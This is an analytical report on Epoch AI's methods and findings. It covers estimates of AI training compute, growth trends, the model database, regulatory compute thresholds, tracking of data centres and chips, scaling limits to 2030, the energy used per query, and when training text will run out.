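Meta's Llama 2 70B allows a better comparison, because Meta published enough about it to use both methods. Training took 1,720,320 chip-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak of about 312 trillion FLOP per second. Epoch AI's *Records*, a guide to the database's fields, assumes 40% utilization and gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Counting operations for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens gives 8.4 × 10^23, about 9% more. OpenAI's two estimates for AlexNet differed by 7%, and when Epoch compared the methods on a handful of models, the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7.

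Epoch prefers operation counting when it has the details, because the chip-time method requires a figure for utilization, which is hard to guess. Cotra's 2020 report assumed 10% for teams that did not optimize hard and 25% for large projects that did, which she called subjective estimates. Researchers at Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft later reached 43% to 52% on large language models, and Google reported 56.5% for its model LaMDA. Epoch has its better measure of utilization, the share of computation that went into training, for 63 of the 3,731 models in the database. For nearly all the others, anyone using the chip-time method has to assume a utilization figure.

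Both methods measure only the final training run, because developers seldom report the experiments they run beforehand, the versions they abandon or the runs they use to choose settings.

### How much ML knowledge the estimates needed

The founders were learning as they went. Marius Hobbhahn began a post on measuring FLOP, which Epoch AI hosts, by writing that he had no experience in estimating FLOP and might have made "rookie mistakes". The group took practical questions to people who trained models. They asked a few PhD students which number format they used, because the format affects a chip's peak speed. Most of the students, including one who said "I press the train button and wait", did not try to optimize their training at all.

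The founders also had help from more experienced people, including some who had worked on OpenAI's analyses. The article's acknowledgments list Hernandez; Girish Sastry, who worked on OpenAI's follow-up analysis; and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that trains and releases its own language models. Biderman suggested that a utilization of about 40% was achievable on A100 chips.

One formula in Epoch's guidance is wrong. A convolutional network processes an image by sliding small filters across it, so the computation required depends on the size of the filters. The article's table of formulas correctly includes the filter size, but its worked example leaves it out and squares the image's height and width instead. With a 400-by-400 image and 5-by-5 filters, this inflates the layer's operation count 6,400-fold and the example's final total about 700-fold. The incorrect formula also appears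 in the table of layers in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the current guide to calculating the database's figures.

The mistake does not affect language models. It could have affected image models, but confirming that would require checking the notes Epoch attaches to its estimates. People who build image classifiers would probably be surprised to see a trillion operations listed for one small layer, so the error suggests that few of them have checked this page closely.

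### From OpenAI's fast trend to three eras

Amodei and Hernandez plotted 15 systems and found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. They first reported 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* still gives. Training compute rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three and confirmed most of them with the systems' developers, which would be harder for outsiders to do.

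Within two months, Carey (2018) argued in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that growth at OpenAI's rate would quickly become unaffordable. In 2021, Alex Lyzhov pointed out that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. At OpenAI's rate, it would have used several hundred times as much.

For *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), Sevilla, Heim and colleagues collected data on 123 "milestone" systems dating back to 1952. Each system had to learn from data, report experimental results, advance the state of the art and be notable, for example by having more than 1,000 citations. Systems released since 2020 had had little time to gather citations, so the group used its own judgment for those.

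They then fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time. To calculate the uncertainty, they refitted the lines to 1,000 random resamples of the data and multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two. The last column below gives their doubling times as annual growth.

| Era | Period | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
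| Pre Deep Learning | 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5× |
| Deep Learning, regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 | 4.3× |
| Large-Scale | September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3× |

Until about 2010, training compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's law, the doubling of transistor density about every two years. Growth then accelerated as researchers adopted deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In late 2015, starting with AlphaGo, companies began training some models with 100 to 1,000 times the compute of the ordinary trend. Compute for these models then seemed to grow more slowly than for ordinary models.

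"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" gives much stronger evidence for an acceleration around 2010 than for a separate Large-Scale Era. The authors picked the large-scale models by looking at the chart, which they called "an intuitive decision", then chose a statistical cut-off that would select them. The cut-off was a Z-score of 0.76, which means that a model's compute (on a logarithmic scale) was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published around the same time. Because the cut-off was chosen to fit the group, it cannot confirm that the group is real. The authors also listed 13 models that could reasonably fall on either side of the line, nearly as many as the 16 large-scale models in their main table.

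They tested whether the choice of cut-off mattered. With a looser cut-off of 0.54, the group of large-scale models grew from 20 to 32, but its doubling time rose only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. They still said they were "not confident" in the distinction.

### Why OpenAI and Epoch's founders disagreed

The two doubling times differ because the 2022 analysis covered more years than OpenAI's and separated the large-scale models from the rest, not because of different ways of estimating compute. Fitting a single trend to the 31 models in the 2022 dataset from the period OpenAI studied, AlexNet to the end of 2017, gives a doubling time of 3.7 months, with an interval of 2.8 to 6.2 that includes OpenAI's 3.4 months.

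Either of two explanations could account for the gap between OpenAI's estimate of the growth rate and the slower one from Sevilla and colleagues. Training compute may have followed a single fast trend that slowed after 2017. Or OpenAI may have drawn one line through two groups, from ordinary models in 2012 to the exceptional AlphaGo systems of 2016 and 2017, and the one-time jump between the groups made the slope too steep. Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation because the single trend had failed to predict what came after 2017, and because a sudden increase in funding could explain the jump. One outside estimate put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at $35 million, against about $4.6 million for GPT-3 three years later. Sevilla and colleagues admitted that they could not tell without inside knowledge whether these projects really were a different category.

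The choice greatly affects forecasts. Over five years, training compute would grow about 200,000-fold with a 3.4-month doubling time, about 1,500-fold with a 5.7-month doubling time, and 67-fold with the 9.9-month doubling time of the large-scale models.

Later data pointed to faster growth in the training compute of large-scale models than the 2022 paper had found. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) put growth for the most compute-intensive models at fivefold a year, a doubling every 5.2 months. That is close to the rate the founders had found for ordinary models. They had warned that the slower growth of large-scale models might be noise, or might come from the global chip shortage, the difficulty of building large computing clusters, limited budgets, or models that companies had kept secret.

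The current figure also depends on which models one counts. Crox's comparison of Cotra's inputs with Epoch's data used a growth rate of 3.6 times a year for physical compute. Over five years, that rate gives about 600-fold growth, while 5 times a year gives about 3,100-fold. The two rates may describe different sets of models, so a forecaster who takes either one from Epoch should check which models it covers.

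### Who checked and paid for the 2022 paper

Sevilla and colleagues thanked 13 people for their help, including Hernandez and Sastry, whose work at OpenAI they were revising, and Lyzhov, whose conclusion they also disputed. They also thanked Biderman, who worked on training models, but many of the others worked on AI policy and economics. The paper appeared in the proceedings of the 2022 International Joint Conference on Neural Networks, so reviewers for a machine learning conference assessed it as well as people in the group's own network. Open Philanthropy paid Sevilla, and Heim did part of the work on a fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. Sastry later became one of Epoch's donors.

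The paper is not entirely consistent, even after peer review. It gives the doubling time before 2010 as roughly 20 months in the abstract, 21.3 in the main table and 18 in the conclusion. It also counts 16 large-scale models in one table and 19 or 20 in others. These discrepancies do not change the main finding, but the public dataset was more useful than the paper for checking details.

### From 123 models to more than 3,700

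The database has since grown about thirtyfold. It held 3,545 models on 13 June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, and 3,731 at a later count. Epoch finds new models through a weekly automated search and by watching news, benchmarks (sets of problems for comparing models) and releases from the main laboratories. It also drew on other people's lists, including Biderman's directory of language models, according to Epoch AI's *Acknowledgements*. Epoch tries to add the most prominent models within days, though less prominent ones can take months.

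To qualify, a model must learn from data, somebody must actually have trained it, and there must be reliable documentation of it. A theoretical paper about a learning machine does not qualify, but an early machine that someone built does, even without a paper of its own. Epoch then marks a model as notable if it meets any one of several criteria:

- it was state of the art for a task of genuine interest;
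- it has a very large number of citations;
- training it cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater;
- more than a million people use it each month;
- it has comparable historical significance, or Epoch's staff consider it as notable as the others.

About 30% of the models qualify, but Epoch's documentation gives inconsistent criteria. The detailed guide requires more than 5,000 citations, while the page introducing the database requires more than 1,000. The introductory page also defines a "frontier" model as one in the top ten by training compute at release, while the guide to the fields uses the top five. Anyone calculating a frontier growth rate from the data needs to know which definition applies.

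A model now counts as "large-scale" if it was trained on more than 10^23 FLOP, a definition that anyone can apply. This removes the intuition that went into the 2022 category, but it also changes the term's meaning, because more ordinary models pass a fixed threshold every year. GPT-3 was far above the trend when OpenAI trained it, whereas a model trained with the same compute today would count as large-scale without being unusual.

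The database has training compute figures for 1,429 of its 3,731 models (38%). Coverage is best for language and vision models released since 2018 and thinnest for models from before 2010, of which the database had only 215 in June 2026. The slow early trend therefore still rests on a small sample of historically famous systems, and its exact slope is not very reliable.

Epoch labels each record with a confidence grade, which applies to the least certain of its figures for compute, parameters and data. In 2024 it redefined the grades as 90% confidence intervals, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*:

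| Grade | Factor by which the true figure could be higher or lower | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reports the details, or only utilization is uncertain |
| Likely | 10 | An important detail, such as the number format, is missing |
| Speculative | 31 | Training time and hardware are themselves guesses |

In 2022 the founders assumed that most of their estimates were accurate to within a factor of two. The newer grades better reflect the uncertainty about the leading models, whose makers publish the least. Researchers can also use the grades to drop the weakest estimates and check whether a trend still holds.

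Other studies build on the database. In 2024 Epoch and Stanford's AI Index used it to estimate training costs from cloud rental prices. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) extended that work to the costs of hardware, energy and research staff, and added data from interviews. The database lists a training cost for 225 models.

### When developers disclose little

In the 2022 paper, Epoch's founders listed undisclosed models as one possible explanation for the apparent slowdown in compute growth among the largest models. *Please Report Your Compute*, their later opinion piece in *Communications of the ACM*, asks machine learning researchers to report their compute consistently. It argues that this would help people separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms and give regulators concrete figures to work with. Epoch meant the calculator on its website to make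 reporting easy.

The leading companies had commercial reasons to keep training details to themselves. Epoch uses GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate because it had to infer the hardware and training time from secondhand reports. When it has even less information, Epoch estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute is known. It uses the curve to find the compute expected for the model's score, then combines the results across benchmarks. To limit the error, Epoch holds back some scores to test the curves and may restrict the comparison to models with similarly efficient algorithms. It also warns researchers to leave these estimates out of any study of how compute affects scores, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

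GPT-5 shows how this approach can go wrong. OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for its main training phase to continue the pattern. But Epoch concluded that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, though Epoch could not give exact numbers for either.

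Epoch based its explanation on the difference between pre-training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and post-training, which refines its abilities and behaviour. Developers used to spend about 100 times more compute on pre-training than on post-training. Around September 2024, they found new ways to post-train models to reason through problems step by step. Epoch estimated that these methods could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, a developer could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million while still spending $2 million on post-training.

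That explains how OpenAI could train GPT-5 with less compute, but it could have used the compute it saved to train a larger model. Epoch argues that OpenAI lacked the time, because scaling up the new post-training methods takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality data, and competitors were putting pressure on it to release a model soon. The argument is plausible, but it relies on guesses about a company's internal decisions, and Epoch acknowledged that it estimated the savings from limited data. Even if Epoch is right about the final training run, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025.

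In 2022, Epoch AI's founders described compute as a measurable stand-in for progress in machine learning. But in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times as much training compute as GPT-4. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models was growing fivefold a year, which would have meant about a 56-fold increase over that period. The largest models were no longer necessarily the best, so data on the largest training runs alone, though a good record of spending, would have poorly explained why models improved.

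Training compute has also become harder to define. If a large model generates the data used to train a smaller one, it is unclear whether the smaller model's total should include the compute that went into the larger one. Epoch raised this question in 2025 without answering it.

At the time, Epoch AI expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5, because the new post-training methods would soon use up a substantial share of the budget. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but testing the prediction requires a credible estimate of the model's training compute. Benchmark scores alone are not enough to estimate it, because a score could reflect a larger training run or better post-training, and GPT-5 had just shown how much improvements in post-training could substitute for a larger run.

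The same problem applies to any leading model of 2026 whose developer discloses neither its size nor its hardware. In response, Epoch AI prioritised models at the very frontier in its 2026 database work and gave less attention to other developers. It also tracks chips and data centres, which can put an upper limit on estimates of an undisclosed training run's size. These estimates are useful, but they belong in the Speculative category, and quoting one without its grade would make it look far more certain than it is.

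### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers also use training compute. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, and such models face extra requirements. Article 51 does not mention Epoch or any other data source, although the dataset directory *Epoch AI Compute Trends* lists Epoch's database as "referenced in EU AI Act for compute thresholds". The directory cites no passage of the Act, and the site warns that its entries may contain errors and that some are AI-generated. Epoch's charts were public while the EU was negotiating the Act, so they may have influenced the threshold, but showing this would require evidence from the negotiators, such as working papers or interviews.

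Epoch's later involvement is easier to document because the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the Act, is one of its paying clients. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, developers announced about two models a month above the threshold in 2024. Cottier and Owen (2025) built a model for Epoch that projects how many notable models will pass various compute levels, based on investment and how developers divide their compute among models. Regulators can use these projections to judge how quickly a fixed threshold will cover more developers than they intended.

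Epoch's estimates are much less suitable for deciding whether a particular company must comply. Suppose Epoch estimates that a secretive developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP and grades the figure Speculative. The 90% interval then runs from about 10^24 to almost 10^27, so the model could be well below the legal threshold or far above it. *FLOP around and find out* points out that regulators rely on developers' self-reports under the EU Act and California's SB 53, which also uses a compute threshold. The paper uses a machine with two V100 chips to test ways for an independent team to estimate training compute, with the aim of supporting international agreements between countries that do not trust each other. Such a team would need access to the hardware, which Epoch does not have because it works from public information.

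## Chips, data centres and the limits of scaling to 2030

AI hardware is harder to keep secret than the size of a model. Data centres are visible from above, chip companies report revenue to shareholders, and customs offices record shipments. Since 2025 Epoch AI has built datasets from this evidence. Its researchers have also estimated how far developers can scale up training before 2030. This work draws more on electrical engineering and accounting than on machine learning.

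Most of the datasets count in H100-equivalents: the number of Nvidia H100 chips, first sold in 2022, that would match a machine's peak speed.

### Finding supercomputers in public reports

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of about 500 systems that began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Konstantin Pilz was at Georgetown University and his co-authors worked for Epoch. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "GPU cluster" over successive 12-day windows, which returned more than 20,000 web pages. OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the names and chip counts, leaving about 2,500 candidates to check by hand. The team added company announcements, Epoch's own model database, and the Top500, a voluntary ranking of the world's supercomputers. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China.

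A system qualified if, when it opened, it had at least 1% of the computing speed of the leading AI supercomputer, so the threshold rose each year. The team then fitted trends to the 57 systems that had ranked in the world's top ten when they opened.

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval | xAI's Colossus, March 2025 | Leading system, June 2030, if trends hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (16-bit FLOP per second) | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7 | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 |
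| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8 | 200,000 | 2 million |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2 | 300 MW | 9 GW |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1 | $7 billion | $200 billion |

Few owners report how much power a system needs, so the team estimated it for 85% of the dataset:

power = rated power per chip × number of chips × 2.03 × PUE

The factor of 2.03 accounts for the rest of the server and the network. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of the whole building's power to the power its computing equipment uses, and the team put it at 1.10 for AI data centres in 2025. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so 200,000 of them need 140 MW on their own, 284 MW with the other equipment and 313 MW with cooling. The formula's results correlated closely with the figures that owners reported.

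The 2030 projection is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper gives two doubling times for power, one year in the abstract and 13 months in a results heading. Starting from 300 MW, power would reach about 11 GW in June 2030 if it doubled every 12 months, and just under 9 GW if it doubled every 13 months.

Incomplete coverage is a larger problem. Pilz and his colleagues estimated that they had found 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. They found 43% of Meta's, 20% of Microsoft's, 10% of Amazon's and none of Apple's, and less than 4% of the custom chips that Google makes for itself. A trend fitted to the ten largest known systems can therefore miss a larger, unannounced one. The finding that companies' share of capacity rose from under 40% in 2019 to about 80% is more reliable, because companies publicize their machines less than governments do, so the gaps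 in the data probably understate the rise.

The team withheld its method for finding Chinese systems because websites cited in earlier reports were later redacted or replaced with malware. That is a good reason, but it means outsiders cannot repeat this part of the work. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used Epoch's data to compare countries and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

### From a satellite image to a chip count

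Epoch launched a tracker of large AI data centres in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its staff estimate what is inside each site. They learn of new sites from the news, company announcements, social media and other databases, or notice them in images of places they are already studying.

To confirm that a large building is an AI data centre, Epoch's staff look for cooling units outside it or on its roof, rows of diesel backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellite are sharp enough to show when land was cleared and roofs were laid. To examine the cooling units, Epoch buys images with a resolution of 30 centimetres or better, on which staff can count individual fans.

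Local permits provide some of the missing data. Data centres normally need an air quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application lists their number and size. The generators' total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, though less reliably at the largest new sites.

Epoch then converts cooling into power. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the capacity of the cooling equipment shows how much computing the owner expects to run. Epoch fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which relates capacity to features such as the number and diameter of the fans:

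computing power draw = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives the power for the whole facility. Epoch assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence.

The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle runs for OpenAI, illustrates how Epoch estimates a data centre's computing capacity. Images show rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each, along with gas turbines and substations. Epoch had six figures for the power per building, some from direct reports and some from its own models, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. It chose 147 MW. At a PUE of 1.4, that leaves 105 MW for computing equipment. The Nvidia chips there have a rated power of about 1,200 watts, or about 2,090 watts with Epoch's allowance for servers and networking, so each building could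 hold about 50,000 of them. Each chip is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100, which makes the building equivalent to about 125,000 H100s. The lowest and highest power figures give 48,000 and 65,000 chips.

Abilene is an easy case because it has six sources. Based on product specifications alone, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Its estimates for real sites fell between 77% and 118% of reference values, but Epoch had adjusted the model using the same reference data after larger errors at first, so that range makes the model look more accurate than it is. More broadly, Epoch estimates that its figure for a site's computing power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

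The staff also have to identify the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model put one building at 1.5 GW. They found the mistake because that figure was implausible for a building of its size. Some of Amazon's buildings have no obvious external cooling, and the model does not work for them.

Epoch also publishes a capital cost for each site, which it calculates by multiplying its power estimate by $38 billion per gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, lists 237 MW and $9.0 billion. The cost is therefore not separate evidence of a site's size.

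In November 2026 Epoch estimated that the tracker covered 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 78%, much more than the supercomputer dataset covered. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, Epoch's published method concentrates on calculating energy use and does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a rival model privately. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* compared the two and found that Epoch expected Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, built for Anthropic, to be the first to reach 1 GW, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. In September 2026 Epoch's own list, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, ranked Colossus 2 in Tennessee first, at about 946 MW.

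Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity every seven months since August 2024. The 2025 paper by Pilz and his colleagues found slower growth, with power doubling about every 12 months and capacity about every nine. Part of the difference may come from the method, because the tracker follows only the record holder and measures 8-bit arithmetic, whereas the paper used the top ten systems and 16-bit arithmetic. Together, the two newer rates imply that computing per watt improves about 1.4-fold a year, close to the paper's 1.34.

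### Revenue, prices and customs records

Epoch AI estimates the world's total stock of AI chips from sales. Its *Methodology* for chip sales data starts with Nvidia's quarterly revenue from computing products, divides it among chip generations using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price. By this method, Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, brought in about $126 billion outside China by October 2025, or 4.2 million chips at an average price of about $30,000.

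In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave totals of 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China through October of that year. Epoch's full model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The comparison supports the method, but the agreement on Hopper chips is not an independent test, because Epoch had raised its Hopper price assumptions partly in response to Huang's statement. The Blackwell estimate is also about 15% below Huang's total, and Epoch listed possible reasons without settling on one.

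Other companies disclose less. For Google's chips, Epoch combines statements by Broadcom, which helps design and supply them, with an estimate of their production cost. For Huawei, it relies on outside analysts.

Epoch's datasets also depend on one another. When its staff do not know which chips are in a data centre, they infer them from estimates of which company owns which chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* in turn lists Epoch's analysis of data centres among the evidence for ownership. Agreement between the two datasets is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement with an outside source, such as a permit or Huang's totals.

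In October 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* put the doubling time for new computing capacity at nine months, which means the chips sold each quarter have added about 2.5 times as much computing speed as those sold a year earlier. Growth was about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a rush for H100s. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI found that they were not statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Rubin chips appeared in Nvidia's accounts. An earlier Epoch figure of 3.3-fold growth a year since 2022 would overstate the current growth in quarterly additions, because it measures the total stock of chips and includes the 2023 surge.

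Peak speed is also an imperfect measure of what chips can do, because running a finished model for users, called inference, depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. By Epoch's newer index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing speed grew 2.6-fold.

Epoch combined customs records with estimates of domestic production and found that 72% of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The supercomputer dataset had given 75% and 15%, which is close for a sample of 10% to 20%.

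Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less reliable. Stewart reported that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with known smuggling cases but does not prove where the chips went. Epoch's separate estimate of smuggling is somewhat higher than those of two other research groups. It excludes the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad, which US rules generally allow.

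### Four ceilings for 2030

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) asked in Epoch's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* which physical limit would first stop training runs from growing. They estimated how much of each input a single developer could obtain by 2030 and how large a run each amount would support.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest possible training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
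| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Fixed by the speed of chips and networks | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Latency limits scaling because some steps of training must happen in order. Data passes through a model's layers one after another, and each update must finish before the next begins. Adding chips lets developers process more data per update, but beyond a certain amount the extra data does little to improve the model.

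The team concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, roughly 10,000 times GPT-4's, would probably be feasible, and that power would run short first. That is about 5,000 times the size of the run for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 MW. The team expected chips to become four times more efficient, a switch to 8-bit arithmetic to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would cut the power needed 24-fold, so the new run would draw about 200 times Llama's power, or nearly 6 GW.

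Data centre power has grown quickly since then. The trend found by Pilz and his colleagues implied 600 MW for the leading site in June 2026, and Colossus 2 reached 946 MW by September. If the largest site's power kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 5 GW, the 2024 report's upper limit for one campus, around autumn 2028. Grid connections and local opposition could easily slow that growth.

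Chip production has stayed close to expectations. The 2024 report projected that the number of chips would grow 1.3- to 2-fold a year. The computing capacity added each year has grown 2.5-fold annually. If chips get about 1.6 times faster each year, as they did in the leading supercomputers, the number of chips is growing about 1.6-fold a year.

Money has mattered more than the table suggests. In June 2026 Epoch projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in that year's third quarter, so further growth would depend increasingly on borrowing or other outside funds. In August an Epoch newsletter on Anthropic still argued that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

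The report estimated what would be possible, not whether anyone will train a model on 2 × 10^29 FLOP. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, yet the company probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor.

In *AI in 2030* (2025), which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch projected clusters costing more than $100 billion and training runs of about 10^29 FLOP by 2030. It judged that the likely bottlenecks in power, chips and data could all be overcome. It also extrapolated benchmark scores in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather prediction, which it had not done in its 2024 report. It expected that by 2030 AI would be able to write complex scientific software from a description in ordinary language.

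Google DeepMind stood to benefit from a study that found no insurmountable barrier to its plans. But the study's main conclusion matches the one Epoch had published a year earlier, and readers can check the growth rates against the public datasets. The projections of what AI will be able to do are harder to check, because a model can do well on a benchmark and still be of little use to a working scientist. Progress in software has been fast. In November 2026 Stewart and his colleagues reported an Epoch test in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox without human help.

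### Working with the electricity industry

EPRI, a nonprofit that does research for the electricity industry, paid Epoch for a joint report on the power that AI training will need. The project combined Epoch's knowledge of how fast AI companies were scaling with the industry's knowledge of how long it takes to connect a large customer to the grid. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) estimated that the largest training run in 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 GW, and that all AI in the United States would need more than 50 GW of capacity, up from about 5 GW. The wide range for a single run includes both the 6 GW from the 2024 report and the 9 GW from the supercomputer paper.

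The partnership with EPRI gave Epoch a reader who could spot errors in its power estimates, the part of the forecast its own staff knew least about. Epoch's methods for estimating power improved in 2025. The supercomputer paper, published in April, applied one server multiplier to every kind of chip and listed this as a key limitation. The data centre tracker, launched seven months later, distinguishes average from peak PUE, uses different overheads for different chips, and checks its estimates against generators and substations. Epoch credits "expert consultation" for one of its overhead figures without naming the experts, so EPRI's part in these changes is uncertain. The partnership also brought forecasters closer to grid engineers, who know more than ML researchers about whether a 9 GW site is possible.

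### The energy behind a ChatGPT answer

Companies rarely publish figures that allow a direct check on Epoch's estimates, but two did so for energy in 2025. That February, Epoch's Josh You published *How much energy does ChatGPT use?*, which estimated that a typical question used about 0.3 watt-hours, a tenth of the widely cited figure of 3 watt-hours.

Josh You assumed that ChatGPT's answer was 500 tokens long and that GPT-4o, the model behind it, used 100 billion parameters for each token. At 2 FLOP per parameter, the answer takes 10^14 FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second but reaches only about a tenth of that when generating text, so the answer takes one chip one second. Including its share of the server and the cooling, the chip has a peak demand of 1,500 watts, and You assumed it would draw 70% of that. Drawing 1,050 watts for one second uses 0.29 watt-hours.

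In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* that the average query used about 0.34 watt-hours. In August, Elsworth and colleagues at Google reported in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* that the median text prompt in Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours.

| Estimate | Watt-hours | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| You, for Epoch | 0.3 | A typical GPT-4o text answer, including servers and cooling |
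| Altman, for OpenAI | 0.34 | An "average query", with no further definition |
| Elsworth and colleagues, for Google | 0.24 | The median Gemini text prompt, including servers, cooling and idle backup machines |

All three figures leave out the energy used to train the models. Google's figure depends heavily on what is counted, and would have been 0.10 watt-hours if its paper had included only the chips while they were working. It is also a median, so it doesn't reflect the requests that use the most energy. Josh You estimated that a question with 100,000 tokens of attached documents could use about 40 watt-hours, and a small number of those would raise an average a great deal without moving the median.

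Altman's figure is the only direct test of You's estimate, because Google's comes from different models and mostly different chips. Altman's and You's figures differ by about 12%, although Altman did not explain how OpenAI arrived at its number. You's estimate relied on guesses about the size of a secret model, the length of its answers and how busy the chips were, and errors in those guesses could have cancelled out. Even so, Altman's number made the older figure of 3 watt-hours look far too high for an ordinary question.

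## When the supply of training text runs out

Developers can buy more chips and power, but they train language models mostly on text that people have already written, and that supply grows slowly. In November 2022 Epoch's researchers forecast that training sets would be as large as the stock of high-quality text by about 2024. In June 2024 they moved the date to 2028. Both versions include dates and calculations, so readers can check how the forecasts have held up.

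### How to put a date on it

The method estimates how much usable text exists (the stock) and how fast the largest training sets are growing, then projects the year when the training sets will be as large as the stock. At that point, developers can reuse all of the text to train the next model, but they can't add more.

If the stock *S* stays roughly constant, the largest training set has *D* tokens, and training sets grow by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is

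*t* = ln(*S*/*D*) / ln(*g*)

Suppose the stock of training text is 300 trillion tokens, the largest training set has 15 trillion, and training sets grow 2.5-fold a year. The largest training set would then match the stock in ln(20)/ln(2.5), or about 3.3 years. Meta released Llama 3, trained on 15 trillion tokens, in April 2024, so counting from there gives mid-2027. Epoch's own models use ranges instead of single values and let the stock grow a little.

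The projected date depends on the logarithm of the stock of text, so errors in estimating the stock shift the date relatively little. At this growth rate, doubling the stock delays the date by only nine months, and a tenfold error moves it by two and a half years.

### The 2022 forecast

After DeepMind's Chinchilla paper called for more training data per parameter, the blogger nostalgebraist calculated that the available text would support a model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Sevilla and four other Epoch founders estimated a set of dates for when the supply would run out.

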